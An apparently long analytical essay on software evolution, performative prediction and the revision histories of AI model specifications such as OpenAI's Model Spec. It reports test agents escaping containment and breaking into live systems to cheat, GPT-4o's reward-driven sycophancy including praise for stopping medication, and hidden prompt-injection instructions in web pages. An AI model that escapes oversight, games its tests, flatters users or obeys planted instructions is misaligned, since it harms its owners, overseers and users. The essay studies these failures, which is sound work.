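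Without randomness, a stable predictor can be very hard to find even where one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difficulty rises abruptly once εβ/γ slightly exceeds 1. Finding a nearly stable point is then as hard as finding a general game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. Computer scientists think an efficient method for this is unlikely to exist. The result holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly, as in the festival example. The festival is easy only because it has one number to forecast. With thousands of forecasts that all affect one another, a programmer may be unable to calculate a stable set.

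Hardt is more optimistic about strong feedback, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the predictor, like the 10,000 people who always come to the festival. The method adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the festival's next forecast, in thousands, becomes (10 + 1.2 × forecast)/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.5, the forecasts go 0, 6.7, 12, 16.3 and eventually settle at 33.3, although ε is still 1.2. The penalty keeps the forecasts from growing without limit, but the final forecast is still wrong, because publishing a forecast of 33,300 brings 50,000 people.

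That is a poor result for anyone hiring toilets, but it may be good enough for a ranking. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each of two videos. The videos' own appeal accounts for 10 and 5 minutes, and the feedback and penalty are the same as for the festival. The predictions settle at 33.3 and 16.7, so the better video stays on top. The order can reverse if the site's influence differs between videos. If the feedback for the better video is only 0.2, its prediction settles at 7.7, below the other's 16.7. Anagnostides and colleagues also caution that a penalty strong enough to force convergence can remove the stable points that were worth finding.

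Most environments contain more than one program, which can add another source of instability. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several forecasters who predict the same outcome and all influence it. The system can settle at a point that is both stable and optimal if they adjust their forecasts cautiously, but it can become chaotic if they adjust too quickly, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course later.

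### Changes that the model leaves out

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the basic framework has no memory, so the same predictor always produces the same data, however often people have used it before. But real nurses may stop trusting the list after a month of false alarms. Other researchers have added memory and loss of trust to the framework, and Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures also covers data that depend on every earlier release.

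A larger omission is that nobody asks whether the loss function, which never changes, is the right one. In the hospital with the identical patients, a prediction of 0.5 has the smallest squared error, 0.25, and every patient is readmitted. A prediction of 0.51 has a slightly larger error, 0.26, but no patient is readmitted. The hospital presumably wants fewer readmissions, so the "optimal" predictor is the worse of the two. The loss function therefore had a requirement gap from the first day.

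Similar gaps can open after release. Suppose the festival's forecast has settled at 20,000, the average attendance, though the actual number varies from year to year. Then the police start using the forecast to decide how many officers to send. They care far more about a crowd that is too big for the officers they sent than about one that is too small. People who live beside the showground, whom nobody consulted when the organisers commissioned the program, ask for smaller crowds. The organisers may decide after seeing 20,000 people on the site that 15,000 would be safer. A recommendation system might change what its users want. In all these cases the average error could stay as low as before, and a programmer who kept retraining the predictor would see no reason to do anything else.

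To serve the police, somebody has to replace the loss function. If the new one penalised each person under-forecast nine times as heavily as each person over-forecast, the best forecast would be the number that attendance stays below in nine years out of ten. Publishing this higher number would attract more people, so the organisers would have to retrain again, towards a different stable forecast. They might be able to use the convergence theorem to work out whether the new loop will settle, but they can't use it to decide that the police should have a different forecast.

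## Is a general AI agent an E-type system?

The festival's organisers knew what their program was for, even if they later needed a different forecast. But a general AI agent may book a train and then prove a theorem, so no single one of Lehman's types may fit everything about it. The agent meets every test for type E as a service that people rely on, but some of its parts and tasks do not.

### Lehman's tests

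Suppose a freelance translator gives an agent access to her email and a payment card. It answers clients' enquiries, orders office supplies and books her train tickets. She would otherwise do this work herself or pay an assistant, so the agent carries out a human activity.

Lehman also asked whether people judge a program by its results in use. The translator judges her agent by whether clients get the right answers and her trains get her to meetings on time. She has no document that lists what each reply should contain. Lehman and Ramil add that people judge each run of an E-type program by the world as it is during that run. An email offering a client Thursday is good only if she is still free on Thursday, whatever her calendar showed when the agent last read it.

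The agent is also part of the environment it models. It infers what clients want from their emails, many of which are now replies to emails it wrote. Its notes on its user's taste in hotels come from the bookings she accepted, but she could accept only the hotels it offered. Its model of itself is more than conceptual, because the data it reads include its own sent messages.

Finally, using the program must change its environment. If clients get replies within a minute, they may start sending three hasty questions instead of one careful email, and other translators may have to answer faster to compete. Nobody has measured these effects. But the order of search results strongly affects what people click, and an agent that chooses what to buy could influence sellers at least as much.

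An agent's generality strengthens the case that it is an E-type system. Godfrey and German point out that developers built virtual machines such as VMware to run several operating systems on one computer, and that people now also use them to study malicious software and repeat scientific experiments. Unlike VMware's developers, who began with a particular use in mind, the developers of a general agent let its users choose most of its uses.

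### What research on agents takes from Lehman

Researchers who write about agents often cite Lehman without using his types. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) mentions his 1980 paper, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, in passing, for the point that software came to support larger systems over longer periods. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) cites it when saying that software evolution was originally limited to code fixes and small updates. That understates Lehman, whose paper already covered improvements, adaptations and extensions. Krentsel and colleagues cite him for the narrower point that models of an environment age. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which examines how changes to the software around a model affect a coding agent's quality, also lists the 1980 paper among its references.

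Citing Lehman doesn't show that agents are E-type, but some of these researchers reach similar conclusions with their own arguments. Dou and colleagues argue that tools, policies and users' needs change while an agent is in service, so "previously valid context can become stale" and procedures that used to work stop working. This is close to Lehman's first law, although they derive it from how people use agents. They propose a design and don't measure how fast the context goes stale.

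### The answer depends on the layer

*The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts what engineers now build into six rings: code at the centre, then prompts, workflows, controls, an organisation's routines and the system's fit with society. A computer executes the code exactly, but the further out a ring is, the more it depends on how a person or an AI model interprets it. Lehman's types suggest dividing an agent slightly differently, into the arithmetic, the training objective, the standing instructions, the single task and the deployed service.

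A language model's arithmetic is S-type. The model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and computes a probability for each possible next word. Given the weights and the text, an engineer can specify the result and check it. The specification has to fix the order of the additions or allow a small error, because computers round. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. This layer can still fail in use. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it too little memory.

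Lehman's claim that one can always divide an E-type system into S-type modules is therefore true of an agent, but much less useful than it was for the warehouse. When the warehouse's supplier began selling by the pallet, a programmer knew which module to rewrite. An agent's multiplications are also S-type modules, but no single one determines whether an email is urgent. If the translator changes her mind about what counts as urgent, an engineer can't look up which multiplication needs a new specification.

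The training objective combines several types. In the first stage of training, the penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if p was a half and 2 bits if it was a quarter. Anyone can check that the code computes this correctly. Developers settle for a good approximation to the weights with the lowest possible average penalty, just as chess programs approximate the best move, so the search for weights is P-type. In later stages, developers may reward answers that human raters prefer, and those ratings record what particular people approved of at a particular time. Developers choose all these formulas in the hope of getting a useful assistant, and they judge the choice by how the assistant turns out, so the choice is E-type.

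Standing instructions, such as "ask me before spending more than £50", apply to many tasks and are E-type. The £50 limit is based on assumptions about prices and about how often the translator minds being interrupted, much as the warehouse's 40 crates were based on an assumption about deliveries. Feldt and colleagues call such text semi-executable, because it helps determine what the system does but leaves part of the outcome to interpretation. They note that people who use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now write instructions for how work should proceed and store them alongside the code. Such instructions can go out of date like any other specification.

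A single task can be of any of Lehman's types, but the deployed service (the model, its instructions, its tools and the accounts it can use) is E-type because people judge it by what it does for them. According to the 2026 survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, changing an agent's prompts, tools or control software can alter its behaviour, and an update can arrive while the agent is halfway through its work. For example, the translator's agent might choose a train under one version of its rules and buy the ticket under another.

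### A proof, a game and an inbox

The table compares three tasks that someone could give to the same agent.

| Task | How people judge the result | What later events can change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem whose statement is fixed in Lean | Whether Lean accepts the proof | Nothing that would make the proof wrong | S |
| Win at chess | How often the agent wins | The opponents, and so which methods work | P |
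| Run a person's email and purchases | Whether that person and the people they deal with are satisfied | Prices, contacts, laws, habits and what the person wants | E |

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user writes a statement in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the proof, or on whether anyone finds it illuminating. A later version of Lean may reject the file because Lean's libraries have changed, but anyone can still check the proof with the old version.

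The S-type task doesn't include choosing the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose a mathematician writes this in Lean for all natural numbers and forgets to require that a, b and c be positive. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so the statement is false. An agent can correctly disprove it in a line or two, but the mathematician learns nothing about Fermat's theorem. Lean can't detect this requirement gap because the file doesn't contain what the mathematician meant to state.

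Lean also doesn't check how the agent got the proof. The statement doesn't specify how much computing time the agent may buy or which computers it may enter, but the agent's owner cares about both. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents working on cybersecurity tests escaped from the closed system meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into live computer systems in an attempt to cheat. A proof can satisfy an S-type specification even if the agent found it by unacceptable means.

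Chess is P-type as long as the aim is to win. If a parent asks the agent to play against an eight-year-old who is learning the game, checkmate in twelve moves wins but may leave the child in tears. The task is now E-type, even though the rules are the same, because the parent will judge the agent by whether the child learns and enjoys the game.

The work in the inbox has no such fixed part. Even for "buy the cheapest printer paper", the right choice depends on whether the translator counts delivery charges and whether she would wait three weeks to save a pound.

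### Can an agent adapt by itself?

An ordinary program cannot adapt to a change until a programmer updates it. The warehouse program could not respond when deliveries slowed, but an agent that read the supplier's email could work out the new reorder level. Some agents also revise their own procedures. *Agentic Software* (2026) describes a cycle in which Hermes Agent, an open-source framework from the company Nous Research, creates a procedure, uses it, detects a weakness and patches it without human intervention. If agents could do this reliably, much of the work that Lehman thought would never end might no longer need people.

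That would be a large practical change, but agents would still be E-type systems. Under the first law, an E-type system needs to be adapted, and the system can do the adapting itself. The objection is really that this need might become easy to meet.

How easily an agent adapts depends partly on what it notices. Dou and colleagues point out that an agent that takes in information only while working on a task can't respond to a change between tasks until the change affects a later one. Even then, the agent has to decide what the evidence means. A run of failed bookings after a website changes its layout probably establishes that a procedure is out of date, but one failure isn't enough, since it might be a one-off exception or a problem the agent has no authority to fix.

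An agent also needs a goal to adapt towards. Robol and Giorgini write that autonomous agents can change their behaviour but usually remain bound to goals set at design time. If the warehouse's owner decides to stop selling the product and doesn't tell the agent, it will still raise the stock level when deliveries slow down, even though the owner no longer wants more stock.

Robol and Giorgini built a prototype agent that can also revise its goals. It worked in a simulated delivery environment with other agents, starting with a written description of the environment and a few basic commands. When it met information that it couldn't use with its existing knowledge and goals, a separate module wrote new goals and the code to pursue them. The agent tried these out and kept what worked. It found workable goals, but had trouble carrying its successful behaviour forward and became less robust as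 the environment grew more complex. The agent also tested whether a behaviour succeeded in the simulation, but in a real warehouse an agent could achieve a goal that the owner doesn't want.

Systems that keep learning need supervision of their own. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, examine medical programs that keep learning after hospitals start using them. Copies that begin identical can come to give different answers about the same patient, because each learns from its own hospital's patients. A program can also suddenly lose what it learned earlier. In a well-known case, a program rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its data. A program that keeps learning could pick up such a pattern after regulators have approved it, so Hatherley and Sparrow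 suggest that regulators monitor every copy.

Their examples change their own parameters, whereas many agents adapt by keeping notes while the model's weights stay fixed. These agents are less likely to forget everything at once, and their owners can read the notes. However, two copies with different notes can still treat the same invoice differently, and someone has to find out whether either is right.

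### Do fresh instructions prevent drift?

A specification takes time to go out of date, and a request to an agent may be only seconds old. If the translator asks for a table for four at seven tonight and the agent books it within ten minutes, little is likely to change in between. Even for the earlier program with 200 assumptions, the chance that any of them fails within ten minutes is only about 1 in 52,000. On this view, agents avoid the drift seen in ordinary software because their users write a new specification for each request instead of using the same one for years.

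This is a good reason to expect less drift in the wording of requests. But the request for a table doesn't specify which card to use, how much to spend or whether one of the guests is vegetarian. The agent gets these from stored preferences, standing instructions and its training. Dou and colleagues use the term "long-lived setting" for the users, decisions, rules and procedures whose effects outlast a single task. A new request may depend on a three-year-old note that a guest is vegetarian.

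A request can also add to this store. Dou and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a report and wants future reports in the same format. The request for the report ends when the agent delivers it, but the format preference may still govern the agent's work after the readers have changed. The objection therefore applies only to the request for the report. The translator could avoid relying on stored preferences by restating them all with each request, but that would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant.

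If an agent has no stored preference, it may invent one. Krentsel and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination, in which an agent acts on a requirement nobody gave it, such as a rule to delete entries after thirty days. The mistake is there from the start rather than the result of drift, so it can happen even with a brand-new request.

### Is an agent like a compiler?

A compiler translates any program written in its language. The till is E-type, but when the shop's programmer changes its tax rate, the compiler can translate the new version without being revised itself. A general agent might likewise have one permanent specification, which is to carry out the instructions it receives. Only the instructions would then need to change, and the user would update them. Lehman and Ramil class compilers as S-type, so a perfect instruction-follower might be S-type too, however messy the activities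 it helped with.

The comparison holds for many everyday changes. When the translator moves to a new office, she can tell the agent her new address, and its makers don't have to do anything. This is one way a general agent may need less reprogramming than the software it replaces.

Engineers can specify a compiler because the programming language has a formal definition, which limits what each program may do. The comparison fails for an agent that takes instructions in English, which has no such definition. If the translator writes "cancel the subscription if the price goes up", two sensible assistants could disagree about whether a 1% rise caused by a new tax counts, and no document settles the question. According to the survey of agent software, an agent's course of action can also vary from one run to the next. That alone wouldn't rule out an S-type specification, which could allow several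 results, but somebody would have to define which results are acceptable.

People also expect an agent to do more than follow instructions. A compiler does its job if it correctly translates a program for paying a fraudster, but an agent fails if it pays a fraudulent invoice because of instructions in an email. The agent has to judge whose instructions count, what the law permits and when to stop and ask, and the right answers change as fraudsters adopt new methods and lawmakers change the law. Feldt and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on logging and human oversight for high-risk systems affect the controls that engineers must build.

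So the permanent specification either leaves out much of what people want or uses words such as "legitimate", which people apply differently over time. An agent that accepted only a small formal language, with commands such as "pay invoice 312 if it is under £50", would be much more like a compiler, but also much less general.

### What could a specification for an AI contain?

Engineers need something to check an AI system against, even if nobody can define the right response to every request. Daniel Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a specification consisting of measures for evaluating the system, acceptable values for those measures, and the real-world facts people need to interpret them.

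Berry's example is a program that picks out photographs containing stop signs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs contain a stop sign, and the program returns 400 photographs, 190 of which contain one. Its *recall*, the share of the stop-sign photographs that it returned, is 190/200, or 95%. Its *precision*, the share of the returned photographs that contain a stop sign, is 190/400, or 47.5%.

Whether a program with these figures is satisfactory depends on its use. If it collects photographs for training another program, its low precision is tolerable, because people can look through its 400 results and remove the mistakes, which is less work than searching all 1,000. If the same program, with the same scores, runs in a self-driving car, nobody has time to check its results. The car would keep stopping for signs that weren't there, and other cars might run into it.

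To set acceptable values, Berry suggests starting with what people achieve at the same task, which for stop signs is probably around 99% on both measures. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the requirement R is to find stop signs as well as a person would. The specification S contains the measures and their acceptable values, and W contains the facts about the world. Berry also includes the training data in S if the program learned from examples. Deciding whether a system satisfies such a specification takes judgement, for instance when it narrowly misses one value and easily beats another.

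The facts about the world can change. Suppose the photographs start coming from motorways, where only 50 in 1,000 contain a stop sign. If the program still finds 95% of the signs and wrongly returns photographs without one at the same rate as before, it returns about 297 of every 1,000 photographs, and its precision falls from 47.5% to 16%, even though neither the program nor stop signs have changed. An engineer who kept testing it on the original 1,000 photographs would still measure 47.5%.

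Acceptable values can also change over time. Berry argues that society can accept a self-driving car that has no more accidents than a human driver, but people may become less tolerant once they have seen safer cars. Tying the threshold to current human performance keeps it up to date in one sense, but the standard could fall if people drive less and get worse at it.

Recall can stop being a suitable measure even though its formula doesn't go out of date. It counts every missed sign equally, and a city that puts new signs outside its schools may want to count those more heavily. The requirement to do as well as a person is the most stable part of the example, mainly because it leaves most of the details to the other parts.

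Berry's scheme fits the translator's agent less well, because many emails have no single correct answer. She could still measure how many of the emails that needed a reply got one, and how many of the replies she would have been willing to send. While the agent only writes drafts, she can delete the bad ones, so a fairly low score on the second measure means extra work for her but doesn't lose her clients. If she lets the agent send replies itself after a good month, it becomes more like the program in the car, and the old acceptable value is too low. After a year of reading its emails, she may also judge replies partly by what the agent usually writes, and a high score would then be weaker evidence that her clients are satisfied.

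## Why have the published rules for AI models been revised?

Companies that make general AI models rarely write specifications in the form Berry proposed, with an acceptable value for every measure. Several instead publish long prose documents about how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, call these documents model specifications and note that little independent guidance exists for writing them. Two of these documents, OpenAI's Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, have been public for more than two years.

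Both companies have rewritten their documents. Most of the reasons they give are gaps in the earlier text or new abilities of the models. A few revisions seem to respond to changes caused by people's use of the models, although the companies don't give that as a reason.

### The revision histories

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) dates Anthropic's original constitution to May 2023. It was a list of principles, some of which Anthropic took from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. That version was about 10 pages long and the next was 63, according to *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record five later updates to the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026.

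The table sorts the main revisions by cause, separating original omissions and errors from later changes. "Deployment" marks changes that came from people using the models, as opposed to outside changes. A new capability or product is a change the company made to the system, and a change of policy is a change in what the company wants. "Inferred" marks a cause the company did not name.

| Date | Document | Main changes | Reason given | Cause |
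|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Constitution | First version | – | – |
| March 2024 | Constitution | One added principle, on respect for disability rights | Research on public input | Omission (inferred) |
| May 2024 | Model Spec | First version | – | – |
| 12 February 2025 | Model Spec | Much more on controversial topics and on customising the model | Experience of applying the first version | Omission; policy (both inferred) |
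| 12 September 2025 | Model Spec | Rules for agents that act in the world; clearer levels of authority | Models were moving beyond chat; public feedback | New products; omission (inferred) |
| 27 October 2025 | Model Spec | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance; when to trust the output of tools | To support well-being and clarify how models handle instructions | Omission; deployment (both inferred) |
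| 18 December 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for users under 18 | To state how OpenAI designs for teenagers | Policy; outside change (inferred) |
| 21 January 2026 | Constitution | A long explanation of values and reasons replaces the list | Claude struggled to apply the old rules to new situations | Error in the original approach; new capabilities (inferred) |
| 18 August 2026 | Model Spec | More on teenagers and on false premises; outdated advice removed | To add clarity | Omission (inferred); new capabilities |
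| 29 October 2026 | Model Spec | New structure around five values; more on context and oversight; most style rules removed | Models are smarter and their actions have larger consequences | New capabilities; policy (inferred) |

The Model Spec's growth from 10 pages to 63 resembles Lehman's sixth law, continuing growth, since experience with the first version probably showed OpenAI what it had left out. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the revision drew on its work in alignment research and in serving users around the world.

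The September 2025 revision added rules for agents because the product had changed. A chatbot that only writes text can't buy anything, so the earlier version had less need to limit purchases. Under the new rules, an agent may act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, including its costs. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose any irreversible ones.

The clearest case of an outdated rule is in the August 2026 update, in which OpenAI removed guidance for models that predated reasoning models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of advice to show work before answering a hard question that required calculation, which newer models learn to do during training. The advice relied on an assumption about the model that became false when OpenAI built a better one, so it would have become outdated even if users and the rest of the world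 had not changed.

The October 2026 revision looks like the largest. OpenAI reorganised the whole document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had not changed its most basic commitments, the "red lines", or the basic order in which a model should obey OpenAI, developers and users, so the reorganisation can make the revision look more drastic than it is.

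Some of the smaller edits are more informative. OpenAI added a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. It probably did so because of the escape from cybersecurity tests three months earlier that Krentsel and colleagues describe. If so, OpenAI revised the rules because an accident exposed an omission in them.

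Anthropic's revision of January 2026 changed both the form and the content of the document. The new version lists what Claude should do and also explains why. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as an account of the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. A list of rules gives a model little help with cases it doesn't cover, but that would have been true in 2023 too. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), however, attributes the added constraints on dangerous behaviour to Claude's growing power. A rule against helping to disempower humanity mattered less when a model could do little more than write.

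Anthropic had replaced the list in practice before it published the new constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Outsiders can't tell from the published versions when Anthropic began replacing the list.

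### Who noticed a problem, and what caused it

OpenAI lists four recurring inputs to revisions of its rules: public issues and feedback, internal issues, changes in its behaviour and safety policies, and new capabilities and products. The first two categories identify who noticed a problem but not what caused it.

A user might complain that ChatGPT encouraged her brother to stop seeing his friends. The fault would be an omission if OpenAI had never considered that a chatbot could do this, or drift if people began using ChatGPT as a companion after OpenAI wrote the rules. Either way, the complaint would count as public feedback, and OpenAI might correct the problem by adding the same paragraph to the rules.

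The release notes therefore don't support a count of revisions by cause. Most updates also combine several unrelated changes, so a count would depend on how one divides them. One can still count how often OpenAI mentions a particular kind of reason. In three of the five updates (September 2025, August 2026 and October 2026), OpenAI refers to changes in the models or in what people use them for. It doesn't say in any of the five that using the models had changed people's habits or surroundings.

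If training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the model's behaviour or the document. The warehouse manager had the same choice when the code and the specification disagreed about the reorder level. If the owner changes the document, the new text records what the owner already wanted, so the date of the revision is weak evidence of when the need arose.

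### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained this in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o produces answers that other programs score, and further training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combined several of these scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had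 been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how adding a sensible signal can make training favor flattery. A user shares a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the established signals, and 60% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores only 5, but 90% would give it a thumbs-up. If training adds w points for every 10% of users who approve, the honest reply gets 8 + 6w and the flattering one gets 5 + 9w. The flattering reply therefore scores higher when w is above 1, even though the users' tastes haven't changed and every thumbs-up is genuine.

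OpenAI reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, a user said they had stopped taking medication and the model replied with praise.

Before OpenAI released the update, the model scored well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the fault, because the new signal rewarded the model for being liked.

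OpenAI first changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, then restored the earlier version of the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the metrics look good.

The update flattered people from its first day, so the problem was a flawed objective rather than drift. The written specification was better than the training signal. The Model Spec of February 2025 already included a rule against flattering users, so the update did not meet a specification that OpenAI had published ten weeks earlier. The company had no test that would have detected this failure.

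Drift also played some part, because changes in how people used ChatGPT affected how much harm the fault could do. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before, and that AI and society had "co-evolved". It gave no figures for this change. Praising someone for giving up medication may do far more harm than overpraising a poem. If people brought such questions to ChatGPT because earlier versions had been helpful, then deployment had made flattery more harmful.

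Flattery remained a problem long after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* includes a change to GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 to make its language less flattering for free ChatGPT users, among others. The revised Model Spec, released the same day, still requires models to approach questions objectively by default, and not to take a side merely because they expect the user to want it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The rule had stayed much the same for twenty months while OpenAI kept adjusting the models to follow it, so these adjustments are not evidence of specification drift.

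### Harnesses and instruction files

OpenAI and Anthropic each write their published rules for a family of models. An agent's behaviour also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and selects which parts of the earlier work the model sees. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, from July 2026, measured how fast harnesses change and whether the changes help.

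The researchers first examined five open-source harnesses for coding agents: Codex, Qwen Code, Gemini, OpenCode and OpenHands. These had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while two established programming tools, VSCode and GitHub's command-line program, had 0.6 to 0.8 over the same period. The researchers call the harnesses' rapid pace "hyper-churn". However, the code of the established tools changed at least as often, with 4.8 to 47.9 changes a day against 2.8 to 34 for the harnesses. The gap in releases partly reflects how soon developers release a change, which is another reason to be wary of counting releases. About 30% of the changes to the harnesses corrected bugs.

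In the second part of the study, the researchers ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs for agents to fix. Holding the model constant matters because users usually blame the model when they notice that an agent has got worse.

The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. The later releases also used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls, which makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs, with a correlation of 0.438, but also used more resources. Changes to how the harness communicates with the model or manages its context were the most likely to precede a decline. All of the researchers' examples of declining quality had passed the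 project's automated checks.

This is better evidence for Lehman's second law, increasing complexity, than for the first. It also contradicts the assumption that frequent revision necessarily keeps an agent satisfactory, at least for fixing these 50 bugs. But the researchers froze the environment along with the model. A release that supported a new operating system or closed a security hole might have mattered a great deal to users without fixing any more bugs. A test of the first law would need to run old and new releases on tasks people bring to them today, and ask those people about the results.

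Programmers keep their standing instructions for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it starts work. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects and found that developers revise them often, mostly with small additions, much as they revise a program's settings. About 70% of the files covered details of how to write the code, 68% the project's structure, and 62% the commands for building and running it. Only 14.5% covered security, and the same share covered performance.

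A revision may correct an instruction that has gone out of date, for instance because the project has moved its tests to a new folder. But an added line often fills a gap that was there from the start. For example, a developer who sees the agent edit an automatically generated file may add a line forbidding it. Developers who only add lines also leave false ones in place, so a file can be revised many times and still be badly out of date. Like the tests on ordinary software, the study's count of edits can't establish how many of them users needed.

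### Other explanations for frequent revision

The first law predicts that the owners of these documents will have to keep revising them, and so far they have. But gaps in a young document would also lead to revisions. If most revisions fill gaps that were there from the beginning, they should become rarer and smaller as the document matures, while drift should keep making new ones necessary. Mowshowitz's finding that the latest version resembles its predecessor fits the first pattern. The timing of OpenAI's updates doesn't fit it, since the company went eight months without announcing one and then made two within eleven weeks. A few irregular updates in two and a half years aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

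OpenAI's Model Spec also needs revision because it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the company's current models do. OpenAI would have to update it regularly even if users and the world stayed the same.

Legal pressure probably contributed as well. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI published its principles for users under 18 that December. Its release notes did not cite either event as the reason, but the Model Spec opens with three goals, one of which is to keep OpenAI's "license to operate". Some revisions, particularly to rules about tone, may also have been commercial choices. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the style rules have been removed. A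 company can add or drop such rules to suit its customers or its brand.

The models also change along with the rules. Between the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI introduced models from the GPT-5.3, 5.4 and 5.6 series, among others. If users were happier in August, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the revised rules, the new models or the harness around them.

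OpenAI tested models of different ages on scenarios written to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. Newer models complied better, which OpenAI attributes mostly to real improvement and in small part to having judged older models by more recent policies. An older model can therefore score lower because OpenAI changed its policies after training it. Scoring the newest models against the 2024 text as well would give some idea of how much the rules have changed.

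### Did deployment change the environment?

The best evidence comes from the instruction files that thousands of projects now keep for coding agents. Programmers had no reason to write these files before the agents existed, and they changed the environment because agents were going to read it. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI told models to treat instructions inside quoted text as information, so that a stranger's document couldn't take control of a model. An agent that applied this principle strictly to everything it read would ignore the instructions in a file that its user wrote for it. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat what its tools return as having authority, if the user would want this. OpenAI doesn't mention instruction files in its note on the update, so the connection is an inference, but the exception is obviously useful for them.

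Hostile instructions are a second example. Someone has a motive to hide the sentence "forward all invoices to this address" in a web page only if the software that reads the page can also send email. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's October 2026 revision listed manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. The earlier list had misaligned goals, mistakes in carrying out a task, and harmful instructions. OpenAI had foreseen the basic danger in 2024, but the danger grows as people give agents more accounts to use. Fraudsters' methods also depend partly on which defences the agents already have.

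The guidance on emotional reliance, also from October 2025, is a weaker case. OpenAI told models to support users' ties with other people, even if a user regards the model as a companion. On the same day, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI then reported 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 1.2 million people. Deployment did change something in their lives, since they could not have become attached to ChatGPT before it existed. But people had formed attachments to earlier chatbots, and OpenAI could have covered the subject in 2024. A single estimate also can't show whether attachment had become more common since then. Estimates for several earlier years would help to show whether OpenAI was responding to a new need or correcting an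 old omission.

Legal pressure is harder to classify than it appears in the table. An age limit that lawmakers would have imposed on any online service is an outside change. When OpenAI revises its rules in response to a lawsuit over conversations with ChatGPT, the demand comes from a court, but the lawsuit is partly a result of deployment, because without users there would have been no conversations to sue over.

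## Must an agent's objective change, or only its way of pursuing it?

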